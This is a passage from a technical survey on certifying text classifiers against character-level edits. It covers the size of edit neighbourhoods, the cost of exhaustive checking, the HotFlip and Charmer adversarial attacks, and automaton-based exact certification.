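| 1,000 | 256 | 511,257 | 131 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | Unicode | 346 million | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |

The one-edit column is exact when no two neighbouring characters in the text are equal. The other two columns give the estimate $M^k/k!$, which is slightly too high for short texts. At three edits, it is about 7% too high for a varied text of 20 characters and less than 2% too high for one of 100 characters.

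Text length $n$ and alphabet size $q$ are nearly interchangeable in the one-edit count, because its main term is the product $(2n+1)(q-1)$. A 1,000-character text in lower-case letters has about as many neighbours as a 100-character text over all 256 byte values. A 20-character text over all of Unicode has far more than either.

The same arithmetic applies to word edits, with the vocabulary as the alphabet. A 20-word sentence has about two million one-edit neighbours with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, but might have only about 20,000 if the edits were to single ASCII characters.

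### What "exponential" means here

Papers on certification often describe this growth as exponential. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that the set of strings to check "grows exponentially with k", and the 2019 paper by Huang and colleagues has a similar remark about the number of typos. Both are describing growth with the edit budget, not the length of the text. At a fixed budget of two edits, the number of neighbours grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long has about a hundred times as many.

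Describing growth with the edit budget as exponential is slightly inaccurate for the first few edits. Strictly exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each time, but going from $k-1$ edits to $k$ multiplies the size of the ball by roughly $M/k$, so the factor shrinks as the budget rises. For the 100-character text, the factor is about 19,000 for the first edit, 9,500 for the second, 6,300 for the third and 1,900 for the tenth.

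The factor shrinks as $k$ grows, but in the long run it averages 95 per edit, so the ball still grows exponentially with $k$. Once $k$ is at least $n$, $k$ edits are enough to turn the text into any string of up to $k$ symbols, so the ball has at least $95^k$ members. It contains nothing longer than $n+k$ symbols, which limits it to slightly more than $95^{n+k}$ members. At the budgets people try to certify, each edit multiplies the ball by much more than 95.

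Formulas of the type $M^k/k!$ are not useful when the number of edits is large. Chauve and Zhang tabulate their polynomial bound on the size of the condensed neighbourhood alongside a sharper bound that they also prove. For a text of ten symbols over a two-symbol alphabet, the polynomial bound is 30 at one edit and the sharper one is 29. At nine edits they are 54 million and 2.8 million. Nine edits can produce strings of at most 19 symbols, and both bounds exceed the total number of strings up to that length, which is about a million.

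The count does grow exponentially with length if the edit budget rises in proportion to the text. A proportional budget is a natural choice, because three typos are a lot in a headline and very few in a long article. Suppose the adversary gets one edit for every 20 characters, over the usual 95 symbols. The calculated ball then has 3,876 strings for a 20-character text, about 29 million for 40 characters, 250 billion for 60 and 2 × 10¹⁹ for 100. Every additional 20 characters multiplies the count by a factor of 7,000 to 10,000.

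### Choosing the alphabet

A 100-character text has about 34.7 million one-edit neighbours when the adversary can use any Unicode character, roughly 1,800 times as many as with printable ASCII. Each character added to Unicode creates 201 more neighbours, since it can replace any of the 100 characters or go into any of the 101 gaps. The Unicode Consortium (2025) counted 159,801 characters in version 17.0, which would give about 32.1 million neighbours. The largest group of additions in version 18.0 was 11,328 characters of Seal script, a historical Chinese script, which account for about 2.3 million of the new neighbours.

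Some unusual characters are a real threat to a spam filter, though few adversaries will attack one with ancient Chinese characters. A variation selector is an invisible character that picks between alternative shapes of the character before it, and the Unicode Consortium warns that sequences of these can be used to attack AI applications. Inserting one is a single edit that a human reader can't see. Replacing a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic "е" is also a single edit, and the two letters look the same in most fonts.

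Working with bytes covers all of Unicode with an alphabet of only 256 symbols, but it also changes the unit of an edit. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses one byte for an ASCII character and up to four for others, so replacing a letter with an emoji can take four byte edits. A byte-level certificate that covers every single-character change to the 100-character text would need a budget of four edits, and the ball would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ members instead of 34.7 million.

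A better way to shrink the alphabet is to have the classifier ignore some differences between characters, for example by converting every character outside printable ASCII to one "unknown" symbol before doing anything else. That conversion leaves an alphabet of 96 symbols and reduces the 34.7 million neighbours to at most 19,197 distinct inputs. A proof for those inputs covers all the original strings, because an edit to the original text causes at most one edit to the converted text. However, the classifier can no longer distinguish Greek from Chinese, so this only suits classifiers for text that should be in ASCII anyway.

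Abad Rocamora and colleagues do something similar with capital letters, which they convert to lower case. Changing "free" to "FREE" therefore makes no difference to their classifiers and uses none of the budget, even though the edit distance between the two strings is 4. Apart from capitals, their alphabet consists of the characters that occur in the dataset. Their certificates don't cover other characters unless the classifier first removes them or converts them into characters in the alphabet.

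### Restricting the edits

One can also define the ball with fewer kinds of edit, rather than changing the alphabet. Huang and colleagues do this in *AdaptDel*, where the permitted operations can be any subset of deletion, insertion and substitution. Another option is to limit which symbols may replace which, for example to model typing errors from hitting the wrong key.

If each of the $n$ characters has $c$ permitted replacements and there are no other edits, the number of strings within $k$ edits is exactly

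$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}c^i.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which characters change, and $c^i$ counts the choices of new symbols for them. With $c = q-1$, the total is the number of strings within Hamming distance $k$ of the text.

The next table shows the count for the 100-character text over 95 symbols under several restrictions. All the figures are calculated and include the original text. The deletions row gives the largest possible count, which a text reaches when no character recurs within a few positions.

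| Permitted edits | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, one replacement per character | 101 | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| Deletion only | 101 | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| Substitution, five replacements per character | 501 | 124,251 | 20.3 million |
| Any substitution | 9,401 | 43.7 million | 134 billion |
| Insertion only | 9,496 | 45.5 million | 147 billion |
| All three kinds of edit | 18,996 | 180 million | 1.14 trillion |

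Ruling out insertions and deletions but allowing any substitution shrinks the neighbourhood by a factor of only about 2, 4 and 8.5 for one, two and three edits. Limiting which symbols can replace each character shrinks it far more. With five allowed replacements per character, the three-edit neighbourhood is about 56,000 times smaller than the full one, and with one it is almost seven million times smaller.

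The deletion row matches the single-replacement row because neither edit involves choosing a new symbol. In most strings in the full ball, the adversary has chosen new symbols freely, and most of those strings contain characters that no one would type by accident.

### The sets that researchers have checked

In the 2019 experiments on keyboard typos, Huang and colleagues let each character change to only one other character. On a real keyboard, most letters have several neighbours. Those of "g" include "f", "h", "t" and "v".

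Their example "you've seen them a million times" contains 26 letters. If each letter has only one possible replacement, there are 26 ways to make one typo, 325 to make two and 2,600 to make three, which add up to the 2,951 variants they report. If each letter could be replaced by any of five neighbouring keys, there would be 333,255 variants.

They also report the largest number of strings that any test sentence required. The table compares these numbers with $M^k/k!$, where $M$ is the reported one-edit count.

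| Test data and edits | Figure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, adjacent keys | reported | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| | estimate | 206 | 21,218 | 1,456,969 |
| AG News, adjacent keys | reported | 722 | 260,282 | not given |
| | estimate | 722 | 260,642 | 62.7 million |
| SST, word synonyms | reported | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| | estimate | 49 | 1,201 | 19,608 |

For character typos, the estimate is within 1.5% of every reported figure, and the exact formula is even closer. With 205 changeable characters and one replacement for each, the formula gives $1 + 205 + 20{,}910 = 21{,}116$ strings at up to two edits. Adding the 1,414,910 ways to make three typos gives 1,436,026. With 721 characters, the formula also reproduces both reported AG News figures and gives about 62.5 million for the missing three-typo figure.

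The estimate fails for synonyms, where it is almost twice the reported number at two edits and nearly four times at three. It assumes that most pairs of edits can be combined. Two synonyms for the same word can't be, because only one of them can take the word's place, and a sentence may have few words with synonyms. Suppose that a sentence has 48 possible synonym swaps, spread evenly over three words. It has 49 variants within one swap, 817 within two and 4,913 within three, which is roughly what the experiments found. A fourth swap would add nothing, because there would be no word left to change. (The reported maxima needn't all come from the same sentence, so an exact match isn't to be expected.)

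Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed all three kinds of edit and every character in their alphabet. Their largest one-edit sets have 33,742 strings on SST-2 and 85,686 on AG News. The one-edit formula predicts sets of this size for long test sentences. For example, a varied text of 240 characters over 70 symbols has about 33,400 neighbours.

These sets are 164 and 119 times as large as the corresponding ones from 2019. The ratios are rough because one team used SST and the other SST-2, and the teams' alphabets differed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also evaluated at most the first 1,000 test texts, so the longest text may not be the same.

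This kind of difference grows with the number of edits. At two edits, applying $M^k/k!$ to the larger sets gives about 570 million strings for SST-2 and 3.7 billion for AG News, which are 27,000 and 14,000 times the 2019 figures. At three edits the ratios would be in the millions. So when a paper reports that it checked every string for three typos, which kinds of edit it permitted matters at least as much as the number of edits.

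### What a restriction gives up

A certificate for adjacent-key typos doesn't cover a missing letter, a doubled letter or a Cyrillic "е". Allowing more of these typos doesn't extend it to those cases, because adjacent-key substitutions never change the length of the text or produce a Cyrillic letter.

A restricted set of edits can be a reasonable model of accidental changes if it includes the common typos, since someone typing in a hurry doesn't insert Cyrillic letters. But a spammer has no reason to stay within that set, so a certificate that covers only those edits is useful against spammers only if something else prevents the others, such as a filter that rejects or converts unusual characters.

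Some of the gaps could be closed with a modest increase in the count. For the 100-character text with five neighbouring keys per character, also allowing deleted letters and doubled letters would add at most 100 strings each at one edit, for a total of about 700. The estimate for three edits would then be 57 million, about three times the count for key substitutions alone but still 20,000 times smaller than the full ball. However, deletions and doubled letters change the length of the text, which many certification methods can't handle even when few strings are involved.

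Other restrictions are harder to state in terms of strings. Some certificates guarantee that the label stays the same when the words change order or when their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them, change slightly. Huang and colleagues note in *AdaptDel* that such certificates typically fail to cover edit-distance changes of any size.

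## Why does checking every string stop at one or two edits?

Exhaustive verification runs the classifier on every string in the edit ball, so the total time is the number of strings multiplied by the time per string. For a 100-character text, a fast classifier needs seconds to check every string within one edit, hours for two edits and years for three.

### One run per string

The table gives the time needed to check one 100-character text over 95 symbols with a classifier that labels 10,000 strings a second, and with a slower and a faster one. The times are calculated for a text in which no two neighbouring characters are equal.

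| Strings labelled per second | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 seconds | 2 days | 36 years | 170,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2 seconds | 5 hours | 3.6 years | 17,000 years |
| 1 million | 0.02 seconds | 3 minutes | 13 days | 170 years |

A text made of one repeated character has the smallest possible ball, but checking every string in it at 10,000 strings a second would still take 3.7 hours at two edits and 1.8 years at three. Measuring verified accuracy on 1,000 varied texts of this length would take about seven months at two edits.

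Even for small networks, 10,000 strings a second is optimistic. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran their exhaustive checks on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their networks had a single convolutional layer, which processes the text through a sliding window of 5 or 10 characters. Their SST-2 sentences average about 100 characters, so each has about 14,000 neighbours within one edit if the alphabet has 70 symbols. Checking a sentence took 2.3 to 4.2 seconds on average, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 strings a second. BERT, a widely used language model with many layers, needs far more computation per string.

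### Where researchers have had to stop

The next table gives the average time per text that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report for one edit, with all three kinds of edit allowed. The ranges cover three variants of the network. The last column gives the Charmer attack's time for comparison.

| Dataset | Exhaustive check, k = 1 | Charmer attack, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.3 to 4.2 seconds | 1.8 to 2.1 seconds |
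| AG News | 15 to 29 seconds | 5.4 to 7.3 seconds |
| IMDB | 130 to 262 seconds | 14 to 16 seconds |
| Fake-News | 972 to 1,224 seconds | 67 to 74 seconds |

At two edits, the exhaustive check ran out of time on all four datasets. A rough calculation suggests that it would take 4 to 8 hours for an average SST-2 sentence and 3 to 6 days for an average AG News text, because the second edit multiplies the number of strings to check by about half the number of strings within one edit. Even at one edit, Fake-News took so much computing time that Abad Rocamora and colleagues cut the test set to 50 articles. Checking 1,000 articles would have taken 11 to 14 days for each network.

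Checking every string is feasible for slightly more edits when fewer kinds of edit are allowed. In 2019, Huang and colleagues allowed each character to change only to one adjacent key, and could check up to three typos on SST and two on AG News. One more typo would have raised the largest set to a calculated 73 million strings on SST and about 62 million on AG News, so the two limits correspond to similar numbers of strings. For word synonyms, where the sets grow more slowly, they could check up to five substitutions.

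Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, also allowed deletions, insertions of adjacent-key characters and swaps of neighbouring characters. They kept the sets small by limiting the position or number of changes. On AG News, they combined two kinds of change and allowed up to two of each (such as two deletions and two key substitutions), but only in the first 30 or 35 characters. On SST-2, changes could go anywhere in the sentence, but they allowed only one of each kind.

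Zhang and colleagues give examples of sets of strings they considered too large to check. Up to four deletions and two key substitutions in the first 30 characters produce as many as 7.5 million strings. Up to four deletions and one key substitution anywhere in a 300-character text produce 20 billion.

Software that lists the strings may also limit the number of edits. The *LevenshteinStringEnumerator* in SeqAn, a programming library for analysing biological sequences, lists every string within a given edit distance of another, but only for distances below 3. The number of strings may not be the reason for this limit. DNA has only four letters, so three edits to a 100-letter sequence give about 58 million strings, which a computer can list easily. Running a neural network on each of them takes much more computation.

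### What exhaustive checks have found

Where researchers could check every string, they learned how much the usual attacks had missed. HotFlip, one of these attacks, estimates which character changes will do the most damage. It uses the network's gradients, which describe how the scores respond to small changes in the numbers representing each character. This is fast, but the estimates can be wrong.

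The table compares accuracy under HotFlip with accuracy under an exhaustive check of the same edits. "Trained against HotFlip" means the training data included adversarial examples found by HotFlip.

| Experiment | Training | HotFlip | Exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, SST, three key typos | normal | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | against HotFlip | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, AG News, two key typos | normal | 75.4% | 65.1% |
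| | against HotFlip | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SST-2, one insertion and one key substitution | normal | 51.0% | 24.4% |
| | against HotFlip | 70.4% | 33.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AG News, two of each near the start | normal | 79.1% | 59.0% |
| | against HotFlip | 85.9% | 82.6% |

In the 2019 experiment on film-review sentences, training against HotFlip raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38 points, but accuracy under an exhaustive check rose by less than 16. The network had mostly learned to resist the typos that HotFlip picks, and many others still changed its predictions. For example, changing "your" to "tour" in "choose your reaction : a. ) that sure is funny !" turned the prediction from positive to negative, and HotFlip had not found that typo.

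On AG News, the same kind of training narrowed the gap between the attack and the exhaustive check to 3 or 4 points. The gap is therefore not always large, but finding its size on either dataset required the exhaustive check.

The gap almost disappears with Charmer, which Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. For one edit, the attack works as follows:

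1. Treat every character and every gap between characters as a position, which gives 201 positions for a 100-character text.
2. Put a space at each position in turn and measure how much this hurts the classifier. If there is already a space there, delete it instead.
3. Keep the few positions where the damage was greatest.
4. At each of those positions, try every character in the alphabet, and also a deletion where there is a character to delete.
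5. Choose the string that hurts the classifier most.

If the attack keeps 20 positions, it needs about 2,100 runs for a 100-character text instead of about 19,000. In the 2025 experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the attack's results with exhaustive checks on four datasets and three network variants. The two differed by at most 0.17 percentage points, and they matched in five of the twelve comparisons.

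Even so, a failed Charmer attack does not certify that a text is robust. The largest gap was on IMDB, where 61.17% of the reviews survived the attack but only 61.00% were robust, so Charmer missed an adversarial example for about one in 360 of the surviving reviews.

The close match is also weak evidence of how well Charmer does at larger budgets. Charmer chooses multiple edits greedily, making the most damaging single edit, then the most damaging edit to the result, and so on. It can miss a pair of edits that flips the label if neither seems damaging on its own. At two edits there was no exhaustive result to compare it with, so we don't know how often that happened.

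HotFlip's large gaps and Charmer's small ones come from different networks and different sets of permitted edits, so they don't give a fair comparison of the two attacks. Charmer's results come from one-layer networks trained to limit how far each edit can move the scores, and it may find adversarial examples less reliably in other networks.

### Why queries alone cannot do better

A procedure that has access only to the classifier's labels must run the classifier on every string within the allowed number of edits to certify a text.

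Suppose an exact verifier can only submit strings to a classifier $f$ and read their labels, and $f$ labels every string in the ball "not spam". Since $f$ is robust there, the verifier must issue a certificate. Suppose it does so without having queried some string $z$ in the ball.

Another classifier, $g$, agrees with $f$ on every string except $z$, which it labels "spam". The verifier makes the same first query to $g$ as it did to $f$ and gets the same answer, so it makes the same second query, and so on. It never queries $z$, so it certifies $g$ as well. That certificate is false, so an exact verifier must query every string in the ball before it certifies anything.

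Choosing queries at random barely helps. If a verifier queries at most $m$ of the $N$ strings in the ball, at least one string has at most an $m/N$ chance of being queried, and $g$ could differ from $f$ on that string alone. At 10,000 strings a second, a verifier could query 6 billion strings in a week. That is about half a percent of the strings within three edits of a varied 100-character text, so the verifier would have about a 99.5% chance of missing the string where $g$ differs from $f$.

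In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) consider a customer who has bought a classifier and can't look inside it. The customer needs only one query to find out whether the classifier gets a labelled example right, but may need many more to find out whether small changes to the example would fool it. When inputs are made of real numbers, there can be infinitely many such changes, and Ashtiani and colleagues show that for some simple classes of classifier no finite number of queries is enough. An edit ball is finite, so checking every string in it would eventually finish.

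The proof assumes that $g$ could be the classifier. If known properties of the classifier rule out $g$, the verifier may need far fewer queries. Ashtiani and colleagues call a set of inputs a "witness set" if their labels are enough to settle the question for a known class of classifiers.

For example, suppose we know that a spam filter only counts exclamation marks and flags a text once the count reaches some threshold, but we don't know the threshold. If a text has five exclamation marks, three edits can change the count to anything from two to eight. We only need to query one string with two exclamation marks and one with eight. If both get the same label, so does every string in the ball, even if there are a trillion of them.

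Neural networks aren't that simple, but a verifier with access to a network's weights can sometimes prove other facts about it. LipsLev, for example, relies on a limit on how far one edit can move the margin. Without such a fact, finding millions of harmless strings doesn't rule out a bad one among those left unchecked.

### Faster hardware and early stopping

Each extra edit adds far more computation than faster hardware is likely to offset soon. For the 100-character text, checking every string within three edits takes between 4,200 and 6,300 times as many runs as checking every string within two. If hardware speed doubled every year, it would take 12 or 13 years for the three-edit check to run as fast as the two-edit check does now.

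Batching runs many strings through the network at once. Like faster hardware, it increases the number of strings checked per second but doesn't reduce the number that must be checked.

Many machines can also share the work, since each string is a separate run. At 10,000 strings a second per machine, checking every string within three edits of one varied 100-character text takes about 32,000 machine-hours. If a machine-hour costs one dollar, that is $32,000 for one text and $32 million for a test set of 1,000. Allowing a fourth edit would multiply these costs by almost 5,000.

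Stopping at the first string that changes the label can save a great deal of time, but only on texts that aren't robust. Suppose 99 of the 180 million strings within two edits change the label. Checking in random order would find the first after about 1.8 million runs on average, which takes three minutes instead of five hours. But the texts one hopes to certify are the robust ones, which have no such string, so the check has to run to the end.

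It makes sense to try faster methods first and run the exhaustive check only on texts they leave undecided. For the AG News networks with 74.80% clean accuracy, Charmer and LipsLev together leave about a third of the test texts undecided at two edits. At a rough estimate of five or six days per text, checking the undecided texts in a test set of 1,000 would take one processor about five years.

### What random sampling can and cannot establish

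One could instead check a random sample of the ball. Suppose we sample 1 million of the 180 million strings within two edits and none of them changes the label. If three in every million strings in the ball changed the label, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than three in a million do.

But three in a million is still about 540 strings in a ball of this size, and an adversary needs only one. If the ball contained exactly one bad string, the sample would have about a 1 in 180 chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, we'd have to check 95% of the ball, which saves only 5% of the checks.

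A limit on the share of bad strings can be useful when the changes are accidental, provided that the sample resembles the mistakes people make. It offers little protection against someone searching for the bad strings. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained a network on randomly chosen typos. Its exhaustively checked accuracy on SST was only 13.7%, compared with 10.3% after normal training, because most random typos are harmless and the network learns little from them about the dangerous ones.

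Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but its certificates rely on a proof that a few edits can't change the vote much, rather than on finding no bad strings in a sample.

### Duplicates, caching and pruning

A careless exhaustive check repeats work. The simplest way to list the two-edit ball is to make every possible edit to every string in the one-edit ball. For the 100-character text, this produces about 370 million strings, roughly twice the size of the ball, because making the same two edits in either order usually gives the same string. Removing duplicates cuts the number of strings to check by a factor of about 2 at two edits and 6 at three, but the ball grows by a factor of thousands from two edits to three. Remembering every string already seen also takes about 18 gigabytes of storage at two edits and 114 terabytes at three, if each character takes one byte.

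Caching means storing the parts of the calculation that many strings share. In a one-layer convolutional network with a window of 10 characters, a single edit affects at most 10 of the roughly 100 windows in a 100-character text. Recomputing only the affected windows could cut the computation per string by a factor of about 10 for one edit and 5 for two, but each string still needs its own calculation. In a model like BERT, each position can draw on every other position, so one edit can affect the whole calculation and there is much less to reuse.

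Caching saves much more if many strings become the same input to the classifier. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to do this. It sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters, so that words that share a possible typo tend to be grouped together. For instance, "at" and "aunt" can both be mistyped as "aut". The system replaces each word with its cluster's representative, and each recognised typo with the representative for the most frequent word it could have come from. BERT receives only these representatives.

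In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adversary may make one typo in every word, as long as the first and last characters stay the same. A typo is an inserted lower-case letter, a deletion, a substitution or a swap of two neighbouring characters. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under these rules, and an SST-2 sentence has about $10^{97}$ on average. But for 66% of SST-2 sentences, all the variants have the same encoding, so one run of BERT is enough to check them all. Most of the other sentences have fewer than nine encodings. They counted a text as not robust if it had more than 10,000 encodings, which was true of only 0.009% of test examples.

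This allowed them to check a set of strings too large for any computer to list. Averaged over six language tasks, the system gave the correct answer on every variant for 71.3% of examples, while a limited attack reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 6.6%. Accuracy on unedited text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%, because the system can't distinguish between words in the same cluster. The result is consistent with the black-box argument, because the verifier uses the details of the encoding to determine which strings must receive the same label.

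The guarantee depends heavily on the rules for typos. For example, it doesn't cover "th movie as miserable", where two words have lost their first or last letter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this defence and others based on recognising misspelt words against their attack, Charmer, and found that relaxing a single rule could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

Pruning means skipping parts of the ball that can't contain an adversarial example. Suppose we know that one edit changes the margin by at most 1, and the margin on the original text is 2.9. Three edits could lower the margin by 3, so this bound alone can't certify the text for three edits. But if a first edit leaves the margin above 2, two more edits can't bring it down to zero, so we can skip the roughly 180 million strings within two edits of that string. Only first edits that lower the margin by at least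 0.9 need further checking, and there may be few or none.

Pruning can save a great deal of checking when the margin is close to what a direct certificate requires. If the margin is 1.5, however, the first edit can raise it to at most 2.5, and any edit that doesn't raise it by more than 0.5 needs further checking. Most edits probably change the margin only slightly, so pruning would remove almost nothing at the first step.

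## Can exact certification avoid listing every string?

For some classifiers, exact certification can avoid listing every string. A verifier with access to more than the labels can sometimes show that many strings affect the classifier in the same way, then check them all with one calculation. The time needed then depends on how many different effects the edits can have, which may be a small number even when the ball contains a trillion strings.

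### Sorting the edits by damage

Suppose a spam filter gives each character a fixed weight, and its margin for "not spam" is the sum of the weights of all the characters in the text. A 100-character text has a margin of 2.4. Its three largest weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and the smallest weight in the alphabet is −0.5.

An adversary can lower the margin by deleting a character with a high weight, inserting one with a low weight, or doing both with a substitution. Replacing the character of weight 0.5 with one of weight −0.5 lowers the margin by 1.0, and replacing either of the two characters with the next-highest weights lowers it by 0.9. The order of the characters doesn't affect the sum, so these reductions add up. Two edits leave a margin of at least 2.4 − 1.9 = 0.5, but three can bring it down to 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4.

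The exact certified radius is therefore 2. Finding it required only sorting the weights, even though at least 562 billion strings lie within three edits of the text.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any weights. Let $w_{(1)} \ge w_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the weights of the characters in the text, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest weight in the alphabet. For $k$ up to the length of the text, the most that $k$ edits can take off the margin is

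$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,\,w_{(j)}) \;+\; k\,\max(0,\,-w_{\min}).$$

The first term is the loss from removing characters, and the second is the loss from adding them. Each edit can remove one character, add one, or both. The text is robust to $k$ edits exactly when its margin is larger than the sum of the two terms. With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each rival class.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use a similar argument for perceptrons, which score an input by adding up one weight per feature. Each input is a fixed list of yes/no features, and the adversary may flip up to k of them. To find out whether the adversary can change the label, it is enough to test the set of up to k flips that moves the score furthest toward the other label.

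### Dynamic programming

Sorting no longer works when the effect of an edit depends on the characters around it. Suppose the filter instead has a weight for each pair of neighbouring characters, so that the score of "cat" is the weight of "ca" plus the weight of "at". Replacing the "a" changes both pairs and also changes the effect of a later edit to the "t".

We can still find the worst edits exactly by using dynamic programming to build the edited text one character at a time. What can happen next depends only on how many characters of the original we have used, how many edits we have made, and the last character of the unfinished text. If two unfinished texts agree on all three, any continuation adds the same amount to both running totals. Only the one with the lower total can lead to the worst result, so we can drop the other.

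For the 100-character text and up to three edits, there are 101 × 4 × 95 = 38,380 combinations of the three facts. Each has at most 191 continuations, because we can keep the next original character, delete it, replace it with one of 94 others, or insert one of 95. The calculation takes about 7.3 million additions, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. If the weights depended on longer stretches of text, we would have to keep track of more than the last character. Fewer unfinished texts would then match on all the tracked facts, so we would save less work.

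Barceló and colleagues apply dynamic programming to decision trees, which ask a series of yes/no questions about the input. They work upwards from the answers at the bottom of the tree:

1. An answer that differs from the current label needs no flips. An answer that matches it can never count as a change, so its value is infinite.
2. At each question, compare two numbers: the value on the branch that the input takes now, and one more than the value on the other branch. Keep the smaller.
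3. The value at the top is the smallest number of flips that changes the label.

This takes a single pass through the tree if no path tests the same feature twice. As with perceptrons, the result covers flipped features but not insertions or deletions.

### Searching pairs of automaton states

Many simple filters are finite automata, including any filter that searches for phrases on a banned list. For example, a filter that flags texts containing "!!!" needs only four states, which record whether the text so far ends in zero, one or two exclamation marks, or already contains three in a row.

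To certify the filter, we can run it on the same characters as the Levenshtein automaton for the text, which accepts the strings within k edits by tracking the position in the text and the edits used. We record the pair of states the two are in after each character. The text is robust to k edits unless some string takes the Levenshtein automaton to an accepting state and the filter to a state with a different label from the text's. Any such string is an adversarial example.

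Schulz and Mihov (2002), in *Fast string correction with Levenshtein automata*, developed this kind of search for correcting spelling. Their second automaton accepts the words in a dictionary, so the search finds all words within k edits of a misspelt one. The search abandons an unfinished word as soon as either automaton rules out every continuation. Finding corrections within one edit in a Bulgarian dictionary of 870,000 entries took about 0.4 milliseconds per word on a Pentium III processor. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) combines a Levenshtein automaton with the rules of a formal language to find small edits that repair errors such as unbalanced parentheses.

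Certification is easier than spelling correction in one respect, because we only need to find out whether an adversarial example exists, not list them all. We can therefore visit each pair of states once and ignore any other route to it, so the simple form of the Levenshtein automaton is enough, despite its duplicate routes.

That simple form has $(n+1)(k+1)$ states, as in the construction that *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018) sets out. If the classifier has $S$ states, the search makes at most

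$$(n+1)\,(k+1)\,S\,(2q+1)$$

moves, where $2q+1$ is the 191 continuations from before. For the four-state filter and the 100-character text, that comes to about 309,000 moves at three edits and 849,000 at ten. The ball grows by a factor of thousands with each of the first few edits, but the work only grows in proportion to $k+1$.

We don't even need an edit budget. We can instead record the fewest edits needed to reach each classifier state at each position in the text. The table shows these numbers for the text "Hi!" and the "!!!" filter.

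| Part of the text used up | Ends in no "!" | Ends in one "!" | Ends in two | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "H" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Hi" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Hi!" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right entry shows that it takes two edits to get "Hi!" flagged, for instance by adding two exclamation marks, so the exact certified radius is 1. The table has 16 entries, while an exhaustive check at one edit would run the filter on 663 strings.

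*Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton* (2009) studies the edit distance from a string to the nearest string that an automaton accepts. If the automaton accepts exactly the texts that the classifier labels differently from the original string, the certified radius is that distance minus one.

The method slows down as the classifier's automaton grows. A filter that flags any text containing all of 20 keywords, in any order, needs at least a million states, because it needs a separate state for each set of keywords it could have seen so far. With three edits, certifying the 100-character text would then take about 81 billion moves.

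### Why neural networks rarely allow merging

A recurrent neural network reads a text one character at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each character. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so the network has finitely many possible states and is technically a finite automaton. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, put the number of states at $2^{bD}$ for $D$ numbers of $b$ bits each. A small network with 100 numbers of 32 bits would have about $10^{963}$ states.

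We would have to visit only the states that edited texts can reach, but almost every edited text reaches a different one. The "!!!" filter is in the same state after reading "cat" or "cut", but a recurrent network's numbers will differ at least slightly, and the difference usually persists as the network reads later characters. An exact method can merge two states only if all 3,200 bits agree, which almost never happens. The search therefore has to follow nearly every string separately, which is no better than an exhaustive check.

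Networks that discard information early are an exception. Suppose a network adds up one vector (a list of numbers) per character and bases its label only on the total, however complicated the later layers are. Reordering the characters then doesn't change the total. Three edits can remove at most three characters and add at most three. If the 100-character text contains 30 different characters, there are at most 5,456 ways to choose the removals and 152,096 ways to choose the additions, so there are at most 830 million different totals. At 10,000 runs a second, checking that many totals would take 23 hours, while checking every string would take 3.6 years. However, because the network ignores character order, it must give "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" the same label.

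Another option is to replace the network with a small automaton that behaves almost the same way. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) do this in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*. They query a recurrent network and build an automaton from its outputs. They check the automaton exactly, then compare it with the network on random strings. If the two differ on a string, they use that string to improve the automaton and repeat the process.

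The final comparison relies on sampling, so the result is not an exact certificate. In the robustness experiments, it guarantees with 99% confidence that adversarial examples have a total probability below 1% under a distribution over all strings. The entire neighbourhood of a long text can also have a total probability below 1% under that distribution.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested how well the automaton method finds violations of a given rule. It found violations in 109 of 138 test cases, while random testing found them in 122. The automaton method therefore missed a violation by the network in at least 13 cases, though it used only about a tenth as many queries.

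Transformers, the networks behind BERT and most current language models, are harder still to treat as automata, because they have no compact running state to merge. Bergsträßer and colleagues study an idealised transformer in which each position draws on exactly one other position per layer. An equivalent automaton always exists, but it can be enormous. For every $m$, they construct a transformer whose size is polynomial in $m$ but whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^m}$ symbols. If an automaton accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an equivalent automaton needs at least that many states. For $m = 10$, that is roughly $10^{308}$.

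### What researchers have proved about hardness

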